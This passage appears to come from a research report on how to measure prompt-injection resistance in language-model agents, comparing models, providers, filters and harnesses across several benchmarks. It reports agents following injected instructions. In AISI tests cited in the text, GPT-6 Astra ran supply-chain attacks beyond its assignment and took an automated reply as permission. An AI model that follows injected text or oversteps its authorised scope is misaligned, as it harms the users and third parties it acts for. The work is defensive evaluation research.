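A model can also avoid following an injection by leaving the suspicious text out of its work. Suppose a user asks for a translation of some product reviews, and one contains an instruction to call the product terrible. The model should translate the instruction like any other sentence. If it silently omits the instruction, the attack still fails, so both responses count the same toward the attack success rate (ASR).

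Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to distinguish inability from resistance. In one type of test, the model has to list every university in a document, into which the testers have inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that follows the inserted text answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Security is the share of the 1,168 tests in which the model does not follow the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore it.

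| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |

Some of the larger Claude models' security advantage may come from dropping more text. An evaluator who saw only the security column would attribute it to the models being better at separating instructions from data. The larger Llama model dropped less text and followed more injected instructions.

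Defences differ in the same way. The published methods SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both gave Llama 3.1 8B a security score of 98% or more. The project's page, *SecFid* (2026), breaks down the 574 inserted texts that the model had followed without any defence. With SecAlign, the model processed 54% of them as ordinary text and dropped 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with DefensiveTokens. Further training that rewarded processing over ignoring raised SecAlign's fidelity on an editing task from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%, so at least this model can drop less text and remain secure.

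Low fidelity can be a sign of inability. Some SecFid tests ask how many items a document mentions, and a model that miscounts by one can appear to have ignored the inserted text. An evaluator could check this by inserting an ordinary sentence that names one more item and measuring how often the model misses it. Fidelity also counts every response except ignoring the inserted text, so a model that refused every task would score 100% on both measures. Hermon and colleagues therefore also define a stricter rate, the share of tests in which the model processes the inserted text but does not follow it.

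### Refusals in tests of hacking skill

Evaluators can make the opposite mistake when they test how well a model can attack. A model that declines to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) scores zero on the task, just like a model that can't write one. If evaluators mistake the refusal for inability, they underestimate how dangerous the model is.

Suppose two models each solve 16 of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. The first tries all 40, while the second refuses 12. Both score 40%, but without refusals the second could score anywhere from 40% to 70%. Leaving out the refused exercises gives an estimate of 16 ÷ 28, or 57%, which is right only if those exercises are as hard for the model as the others. A model may well refuse the most serious exercises, which may also be the hardest, so it is safer to report the whole range.

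Refusals can also distort the relation between measured hacking skill and capability. If providers train their newer models to refuse more, measured skill may level off while actual skill keeps rising. The best solution is to test a version without refusal training, where the provider offers one. Researchers who use language models to attack other models have the same problem, and some first remove the attacking models' refusals. But an evaluator who wants to know how much the public product helps a would-be hacker should count refusals as failures.

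### What to record

Four rates, each with a clear denominator, make it much easier to tell inability from resistance:

| Rate | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Runs in which the model takes a step towards the attacker's goal | Runs in which the injection reached the model |
| Completion rate | Runs that end with the attacker's goal achieved | Runs with an attempt |
| Refusal rate | Runs in which the model openly declines to go on | All runs, with and without an attack reported separately |
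| Benign utility | Ordinary tasks completed | All ordinary tasks, with no attack |

An attack can fail because the agent never opens the page that contains the injection. Huang and colleagues' attack system distinguishes these failures from cases in which the agent saw the injection and didn't click. If an evaluator counts unseen injections as resisted, an agent that explores less of a website will look safer.

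Huang and colleagues' eight models had benign utility between 41.2% and 78.4%, so they differed a good deal in ability. To check more directly whether a model can finish the attacker's task, evaluators can give it that task as a normal user request. For example, a project's owner might legitimately ask the model to add a key. If the model does this 90% of the time on request but only 20% of the time after starting to follow an injection, inability is unlikely to be the main reason the attacks fail.

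An evaluation can also include an attacker goal that requires almost no skill. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it is too much work. It adds a goal to WASP that only requires the agent to click a highlighted link to an outside website. Because this goal takes so little work to complete, the attack success rate is close to the attempt rate.

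Measuring completion rates takes many runs, because only the runs in which the model attempts the attack count. GPT-4o's 4% in WASP is one completed attack in 27 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%. Models also differ in which injections they follow. A strong model may follow only a few short, plausible ones that are easy to finish, and its completion rate will then overstate its ability.

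### Whether failed attempts matter

For a company choosing a product today, ASR for complete attacks is more useful than a measure of how often agents attempt them. The company loses nothing when an agent tries to leak a password but fails. Complete attacks are also easier to verify, since a program can check whether a key exists, while somebody has to judge whether an agent was pursuing the attacker's goal.

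Failed attacks can still do harm. In Huang and colleagues' tests, attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed from 61.9% to 44.4%. An agent that clicks on a planted link may also land on a page with further malicious content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cautiously counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack.

The attempt rate also gives some warning about later models. If a successor to the weak model in the first example still followed 60% of injections but completed 90% of those, its ASR would rise from 15% to 54%, and a company that had relied on the 15% figure would be unprepared. A milder version of this happened with the two GLM models, where the newer one clicked about as often as the older one but had almost twice the ASR.

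The forecast fails when a provider changes how often its models follow injections. In Huang and colleagues' pop-up attacks, the click rate fell from 75.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ASR fell from 14.0% to 2.3%. The older model's attempt rate would have suggested a much higher risk for the newer model. The attempt rate is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on ASR for a more competent model that follows the same injections equally often.

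## Provider and model family

The click rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5 differed so much that something other than ability had probably changed between versions. Providers train their models to resist attacks, write default instructions and add filters, and some do much more of this than others. The provider can therefore be a confound, as in the earlier example with six models.

### What a provider adds to a model

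Security training such as SecAlign changes the model itself. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train a model to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that follows an injected instruction. The effect of such training is hard to measure in commercial models because providers don't offer the same model with and without it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight Llama models with their SecAlign versions, running each model on 400 combinations of task and attack.

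| Model | ASR, original | ASR, with SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The training cut ASR by more than half on the smaller model and by about three-quarters on the larger one. The effect of size is much less clear. The larger model was slightly easier to attack without the training and slightly harder with it, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

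If a provider had given the training only to its flagship, an evaluator comparing the original 8B model with the trained 70B model would find that ASR falls from 25.8% to 7.8%. That 18-point drop would look like an effect of capability, although the table gives almost no evidence that a larger model is safer by itself.

Providers can also add their own instructions before the user's, in a system prompt. Chatbot apps usually have a long one, while customers who reach a model through its API (the interface for other software) mostly write their own. A prompt alone can change ASR substantially. Nguyen and colleagues told five models to follow only the user's original instruction, and repeated this after every step. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, mean ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Four of the models did only seven of the ten tasks with this prompt, so the size of the drop is approximate.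 An evaluator who compares one company's app with another company's bare API could easily mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between models.

The ranking of the models may depend less on the prompt. Bazinska and colleagues ran every scenario with both a minimal and a more elaborate system prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model with each.

Filters are separate programs, often small language models, that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. How much they help depends on what their developers trained them to catch. In INFUSE, two filters made for chat, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, lowered ASR on the vulnerable tasks only to about 44%.

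Providers often apply filters by default, so the evaluator has to find out whether they are on. Dziemian and colleagues asked providers that had filters on their APIs to switch them off, so that the study would compare models rather than filters. Bazinska and colleagues tested closed models with their usual guardrails, so the same closed model could do better in their study than in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

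### Whether hardening belongs to capability

Providers have good reasons to protect their flagship models best. Customers give these models the most access and the most important work, and a public failure would be especially damaging. But providers rarely publish how much security training each model received, so outsiders can't tell how often providers do this.

If a provider hardens its flagship more than its other models, a buyer doesn't need to separate the hardening from the capability, because the two come together. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of capability has to decide whether to hold the hardening fixed or count it as part of being more capable. That choice depends on why the more capable models get more protection.

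A company may choose one model as its flagship and then give it both a larger training run and more security hardening. The choice affects capability and security separately, so hardening is a confound. Another company may require extra hardening for any model above a certain level of capability. In that case capability leads to hardening, which makes hardening a mediator. A regulator who wants to know whether the problem will shrink as models improve could reasonably include hardening in the effect of capability, but the forecast would fail if the company dropped its rule.

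The same training may also work better on more capable models. SecAlign reduced ASR by 55% on the 8B model and by 74% on the 70B model. This fits the idea, but two models from different releases are weak evidence. If an evaluator gives every model the same training, the estimated effect of capability still includes this benefit, because only the amount of training is fixed.

For causal questions, it is usually better to treat hardening as a separate factor from capability, and to report the result for the finished products next to it. An estimate that combines the two is useless to a developer who wants to know what happens if the security work stays the same. There is still a case for always counting hardening as part of capability, because nobody can buy the unhardened flagship and knowing whose instructions to follow is arguably a skill like any other.

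### Two public competitions

Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is one of the largest attempts to compare finished models under the same conditions. Models worked with tools, code or a computer screen in its 41 scenarios, 37 of which counted towards the results. Participants saw random aliases instead of model names, so reputation couldn't influence which models they attacked. They also saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers seldom have.

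ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between ASR and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with capability having a strong protective effect, no effect, or a mildly harmful effect.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, ASR followed capability more closely, falling from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, as one would expect if capability protected models. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus alone, so a few lucky attempts can't explain the differences. But three models would fall in the expected order one time in six by chance, and only Haiku ran with reasoning on. Even if the trend is real, it could come from extra hardening of the larger models.

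Models from different providers can differ a lot in attack success rate (ASR) at the same level of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet Gemini's ASR was 8.5% and Kimi's was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This pair exaggerates the difference, because Kimi K2 can't process images and its ASR therefore excludes the scenarios with a computer screen, where Gemini's ASR was highest, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have been the easiest model to attack, but by a much smaller margin.

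An earlier competition on the same platform had a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of their scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, called ART, and ran it on 19 models. More capable models, again as measured by GPQA, tended to resist somewhat better, but there were many exceptions.

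Some of the exceptions came from a single provider. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability scores but very different ASRs, with o3-mini among the easiest models to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. Comparing models from one provider removes only some of the differences between them. For example, o4-mini is newer than o3-mini and may have had different security training. It was also not in the live competition, so nobody had written attacks specifically for it.

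Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one model often worked on others from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Models that share weaknesses aren't independent evidence. Adding four more Claude models to a comparison set makes the estimate for Claude more precise, but gives much less support to a general claim about capability.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

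A capability ladder avoids many of the differences between providers. Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark, b3, includes several short ladders. It has ten fictional applications, such as a travel planner and a legal assistant, each stopped at the point where the model must respond to text containing an attack. The researchers collected 194,331 attacks through an online game with 947 players and chose 210 of the strongest. They ran each of these five times in each version of its application. The vulnerability score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the attacks achieved their goals on average, so lower is better.

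With reasoning off, larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones in the same family. Switching reasoning on made most models more secure, except for a few of the smallest, and larger models then did modestly better. These are the scores with reasoning on:

| Family | Smallest tested | Middle | Largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.38 (nano) | 0.31 (mini) | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.53 (Flash-Lite) | 0.50 (Flash) | 0.36 (Pro) |
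| gpt-oss | 0.45 (20B) | – | 0.44 (120B) |
| Claude 4 | 0.25 (Sonnet) | – | 0.31 (Opus) |

Security improves with model size in two families, hardly changes in a third, and worsens in the fourth. The most secure model overall is a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on, which doesn't fit the idea that providers always harden their flagship models most.

Although size made little difference, Bazinska and colleagues found a clear correlation between security and an index of how well models perform as agents. These results are compatible because a recent small model can be more capable than an older large one. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were conspicuous exceptions to the correlation, as they had the highest capability scores but ranked only 8th and 14th in security.

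INFUSE tests complete jobs rather than single responses. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software, and hid 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output. A language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. In 26,220 attack runs without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across the models and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

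The following table compares pairs of models from INFUSE. The last column is benign utility, as scored by the judge.

| Smaller and larger model | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% and 22.0% | 17.5% and 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 18.7% and 13.8% | 62.5% and 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 20.9% and 25.7% | 72.5% and 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Flash | 17.6% and 23.2% | 67.5% and 60.0% |
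| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% and 26.3% | 65.0% and 92.5% |

The larger model had a lower ASR in only two of the five pairs. But the larger Qwen and Gemini models were slightly worse at the ordinary tasks, so they were not more capable at this kind of work. In four of the five pairs, the model with the higher benign utility had the lower ASR. The exception was GPT-5, which did far better than GPT-5 Nano at the tasks but followed about three times as many injections. With 40 ordinary tasks per model, a 5-point gap in benign utility is only two tasks, so the order within the Qwen pair could easily be chance.

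Most of these pairs differ in more than model size. The two Llama models come from different releases, and the smaller one is from the newer release. The larger Qwen model ran with twice the context length of the smaller one. Coverage also differed, with 1,977 attack runs for Gemma 3 12B and 1,622 for the 27B model. Average ASRs for individual tasks ranged from 4.6% to 51.6%, so if the larger model was not tested on some of the easiest tasks to attack, part of its advantage came from the choice of tasks. An evaluator can rule this out by comparing the two models only on combinations that both completed.

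A gradient found in one test may not hold in another. GPT-5 was more secure than GPT-5 Nano in b3 but much less secure in INFUSE. The kind of attack may explain this. Based on their analysis of the runs, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions in files for necessary steps in its task. That mistake is easier to make during a long command-line job than when a travel planner comes across a phishing link.

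Comparing two versions of the same product can be more informative than comparing two sizes. In INFUSE, GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.4 both had 92.5% benign utility, but the judge found that injections had influenced GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. A difference in security training is a natural explanation. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a program that checked for concrete traces of the attacks recorded a smaller drop, from 25.8% to 19.6%.

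### How much the family name explains

Dziemian and colleagues' conclusion that family matters more than capability doesn't hold in every data set. INFUSE sorts its 19 models into six families, whose average ASRs range from 10% for Claude to 26% for Llama and Gemini. We calculate from the published rates that differences between these averages account for about 33% of the variance in ASR. This is hardly more than the 28% (5 ÷ 18) that sorting the models into six groups at random would account for on average.

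The likely reason is that the labels are too broad. INFUSE's GPT group spans several generations, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and its ASRs range from 8.4% to 33.8%. A stricter definition would limit a model family to models with a shared training lineage, such as the GPT-5 models of one release. The three Claude models in the Arena were a family in this sense, and their ASRs were close together. An evaluator who records only "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for each model will group together models trained in very different ways.

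INFUSE also found a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between ASR and scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. The plot shows 16 models but omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the ordinary tasks. Including GPT-5 would probably have weakened the correlation, since its ASR was above average.

Provider is also confounded with openness. INFUSE ran its seven open-weight models, all small (3 to 32 billion parameters), on local machines and reached its twelve closed models through APIs. The sizes of most of the closed models are undisclosed. The average ASR was 20.2% for the open models and 19.2% for the closed ones. Openness could still matter, because the two groups also differ in size, serving route and provider, and these differences could offset its effect.

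A provider that publishes both open-weight and closed models offers a better comparison. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight family, in the same month as GPT-5. In b3, the larger gpt-oss model had a vulnerability score of 0.44, worse than even GPT-5 nano at 0.38. The same company made both, so a difference between companies can't explain the gap. It could come from filters on the API, additional training or capability.

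### Testing the model without the service

Switching off the provider's filters is the most direct way to separate a model from the service around it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this in September 2026 when it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assignment without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI disabled the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts harmful code into software that others use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%.

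All three models came from one provider, so differences between companies did not affect the comparison. AISI did not measure OpenAI's public services, so the figures can't show how those services compare. If GPT-6 Astra's classifiers stopped more than 78% of its completed attacks, the protected Astra would have a lower completion rate than an unprotected GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the rates this way gives only a rough estimate, because an agent may try another route when a filter blocks it. An evaluator who wants to compare the services has to test each model again with its filters on.

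We also can't tell from this result how much of the increase comes from capability, since these rates combine attempting an attack with completing it. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Its requests for permission suggest that the models differed in more than skill. They may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test.

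Like refusals, filters can hide a model's hacking skill. In December 2026, AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the tested models lacked the guardrails of the public versions. With those guardrails on, the newer models might have failed too.

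Reports should include the configuration in the model's name. AISI's account of an earlier incident does this, listing one of the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol "with cyber classifiers" disabled. Often only the provider can switch the filters off, but outside evaluators can still note whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter if the API reports the two differently.

### Hosts and changing versions

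Several companies may host the same open-weight model. A host may compress the parameters to save memory, shorten the context, format conversations differently or add a filter. Any of these could change how the model responds to an attack or how well it does on a capability benchmark, so the security and capability scores should come from the same host.

Little evidence shows how much the host matters for security. In one check, Nguyen and colleagues changed only the route through which they reached a model, and ASR moved by 2.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. A single check can't rule out larger effects with other hosts, especially those that compress models heavily. But even 2.5 points would matter in a comparison such as the Arena, where the three Claude models were less than one point apart.

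The host can also vary with the provider in a comparison set. Bazinska and colleagues reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through those companies' own APIs, and most of the open-weight models through OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes requests on to various hosts, so naming it doesn't identify who ran the model. Two Claude models changed hosts during the study, since players attacked them through Amazon's Bedrock service and the researchers later evaluated them through Anthropic's API. To measure the effect of hosting, an evaluator can run one open-weight model on two or three hosts and on a local machine, with the same attacks and settings. The spread in the results gives a rough idea of how large a difference between models must be to be meaningful.

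Closed models can change during a study. Many providers offer a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay the same, and a general name that always points to the current version. In INFUSE, nine of the twelve closed models ran under names marked "latest". If a provider updates such a model during the study, the earlier and later runs use different models under the same name. Using a dated version reduces this risk, but the provider may still change the filters in front of it.

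The judge can change too. Nguyen and colleagues scored every run with GPT-4o-mini but didn't list a dated version. An update to the judge could shift the ASR of whichever models they tested later, and that shift would look like a difference between models. Storing the full record of each run lets researchers rescore all the runs with one judge.

Providers can also withdraw models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before Nguyen and colleagues had measured its benign utility, so the model has 519 attack runs but no baseline. Capability ladders that reach back several years are especially vulnerable to such retirements. It makes sense to test the oldest closed models first and to include some open-weight models, which remain available even if their provider stops offering them.

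To detect changes, an evaluator can repeat a fixed set of attacks at the beginning and end of the study, and spread each model's runs over the whole period instead of testing one model after another. An 80% chance of detecting a small change, such as a rise in ASR from 20% to 25%, requires about 1,100 independent runs on each date. A few dozen repeated attacks will only reveal a large change, such as a new filter that blocks nearly everything.

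## Tools and the software around the model

Nguyen and colleagues ran all 19 models in one harness, mini-SWE-agent, which only lets a model run commands in a terminal. Many people use the same models in larger products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These products give a model different tools and instructions, which can change its ASR. If the more capable models in a comparison set also run in different harnesses, the harness is a confound.

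### How a harness turns text into actions

A language model only produces text. The harness sends it instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, looks for a tool call in the reply, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Then it sends everything again. Each round is a step, and the run continues until the model stops calling tools or the harness ends it.

The attempt rate defined earlier counts only runs in which the injection reached the model. Harnesses also affect how many injections get that far, so the formula for a whole test needs another factor:

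ASR = P(read) × P(follow | read) × P(finish | follow).

Suppose a model follows 20% of the injections it reads, whichever harness it runs in. In one harness, it reads 90% of the injections and completes 80% of the injected tasks it starts, so its ASR is 14.4%. In another, it reads 50% of them and completes 50% of the tasks it starts, so its ASR is 5%.

Tool definitions tell the model which tools it has and how to call them. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens per step in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A command that prints a whole file will show the model any injection in it, but a search tool that returns only matching lines may not. Tools also limit the harm an agent can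 do, since an agent that can't send email can't forward anyone's messages. Some harnesses run web tools outside the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the agent works. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) disabled these tools to stop coding agents from looking up solutions. In a security test, such a tool could carry stolen data past the sandbox's network restrictions.

The harness also has to find the tool call in each reply and check its format. One harness may reject a call with a missing bracket while another repairs it. A model that often gets the format wrong will open fewer files and complete fewer harmful actions, and so look more secure than it is. Automatic retries can have the opposite effect. If a harmful action fails because a server is briefly unavailable, the harness may complete it without a further decision by the model.

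Differences between models can disappear when the harness does enough of the work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested models on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which were identical for seven models. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. A security test with a harness like the original could easily miss differences in how well models finish an attack.

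When a long run fills the model's context, Claude Code and OpenCode summarise older parts of the conversation, while mini-SWE-agent ends the run. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent ended 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B this way, most of them on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. A run that ends early exposes the model to fewer injections. A summary can remove an injection before the model acts on it, but it could also keep the injected instruction and omit that it came from an outside file, which might make it look like part of the user's request.

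Permission prompts mainly affect whether an attempted attack causes harm. A harness may ask the user before it deletes a file or contacts a server, and the attack fails if the user refuses. An automated test has no user, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to answer. Approving every request removes the protection, while refusing every request also blocks ordinary work. The answer can also affect the model's behavior, as when GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated the automatic reply in AISI's test as approval. Every model should get the same answers, and the evaluator should count a request to carry out the attacker's action as an attempt.

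Stopping rules affect how much the model reads and how much harm it can do. A harness that asks the model to check its work before finishing gives it more text to read and more time to complete an injected task, but also another chance to notice that something is wrong. A harness can also end a run by accident when a response reaches the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue in that case, while OpenCode does not.

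### Changing only the harness

Most experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness have measured coding rather than security. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. Each combination attempted the same 50 terminal tasks once, for 300 runs in total.

| Harness | Qwen, tasks solved | MiniMax, tasks solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
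|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The harness changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points. Even the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. Token use differed about fortyfold, but part of that difference probably comes from how tokens are counted, which Vats and Golev acknowledge varies between harnesses. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 700 tokens per step, less than mini-SWE-agent uses for its instructions and tool definitions alone, so Goose may not count much of the text that a harness resends at every step.

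Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also compared harnesses on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four harnesses that come with it. Changing the harness changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. But each combination ran only once on 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%, but this is weak evidence because there were so few runs.

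Dan and colleagues found the reverse with far more tasks. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their revised coding benchmark, including a subset of 51 hard tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43 and 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41 and 45 |
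| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21 and 32 |

The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7%, and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. But the harness had a large effect on Inkling, whose success rate was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. On the hard tasks, the difference was 11 out of 51, or about 22 points. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could not differ much between harnesses because they solved nearly every task in all of them.

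None of these three studies shows how much the results would have changed if the researchers had repeated a run in the same harness. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeating some of the runs with every setting unchanged. On 45 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged rerun reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over all pairs of runs). Switching harnesses also reversed 13%, while switching models reversed 26%. No harness was reliably better on average across the seven models.

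Some models' scores did differ noticeably between harnesses. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In OpenCode, 34 of its runs ended because a response reached the maximum length, and all but one of those runs failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 difficult tasks. Using one of these harnesses for every model in a comparison could therefore favour some models over others.

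Equal coding scores do not guarantee equal exposure to attacks. Liu and Han found that agents edited almost the same files after switching harnesses as after a rerun. But the agents could have read different files, and any file they read could contain an injection.

### Why other published gaps are larger

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model when capable models work on long tasks. They collected published results for the same model in different harnesses, and most of the gaps were between 7 and 16 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some gaps were larger. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one.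 The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

One experiment tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, with two runs of each model and harness combination. The fullest harness had retries, compression of old context and checks on the model's work, while the simplest had none of these. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was only 2.5 to 5 points.

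The larger effects arose partly because the harnesses differed more. The general-purpose harness was not designed for coding, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately left useful functions out of their simplest one. The production harnesses in Liu and Han's study all work well enough that people use them every day. An evaluator should expect a smaller difference between two good harnesses than between a good harness and a bare loop.

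Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which makes the effect of the model small by design. The same harness effects would look less important across models with a wider range of capability. They report that the order of two models reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals involve a lead of half a percentage point, which is one result out of 200.

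A faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark can also produce a large gap in scores. Liu and Han describe a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who used the minimal adapter would mostly be measuring a setup mistake.

Finally, people are more likely to publish and collect large gaps than small ones. Some results in the collection come from companies describing improvements to their own harnesses, and many published comparisons rest on a single run. Liu and Han report that ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. These problems don't fully explain the largest gaps, but they make the collection a poor guide to the typical effect.

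### Replaying successful attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether injections that had worked in mini-SWE-agent would also work in Claude Code or Codex CLI. They took combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded once and reran each in a new harness. Of 456 replays, 102 (22.4%) succeeded.

Some of the 78% of attacks that failed in the new harnesses may have failed for reasons other than the harness. The reruns in the Arena showed that an attack that works once may fail the next time, even on the same model. Attacks selected because they succeeded once will therefore include some lucky successes. To isolate the effect of the harness, we need to know how many of the attacks would have succeeded again in mini-SWE-agent, and the main results of the replay don't include that number.

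We can still work out a minimum. Let *p* be the chance that a particular attack succeeds in any one run. Among attacks that succeeded once, the expected share that succeed again in the same harness is

mean of *p*² ÷ mean of *p*.

Provided that the replayed attacks are a fair sample of the successful ones, the expected share that succeed again lies between the original ASR, which is the mean of *p*, and 100%. It equals the original ASR if every attack has the same chance of success, because a first success then doesn't make a second more likely, and 100% if every attack either always or never works.

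| Model and new harness | Replays | Original ASR, the minimum expected from a rerun | Still successful in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 25 | 9.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Claude Code | 122 | 46.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Code | 98 | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Codex CLI | 118 | 46.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano, Codex CLI | 43 | 11.6% | 9.3% |
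| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 50 | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Weighted by the number of replays, the original ASR averages 39%. Rerunning these attacks in mini-SWE-agent should therefore have reproduced at least 39% of the successes, but the new harnesses reproduced only 22.4%. On these assumptions, changing the harness reduced attack success by between 43% and 78%. That is still a large effect, but the usual reading of the replay gives only the 78% figure.

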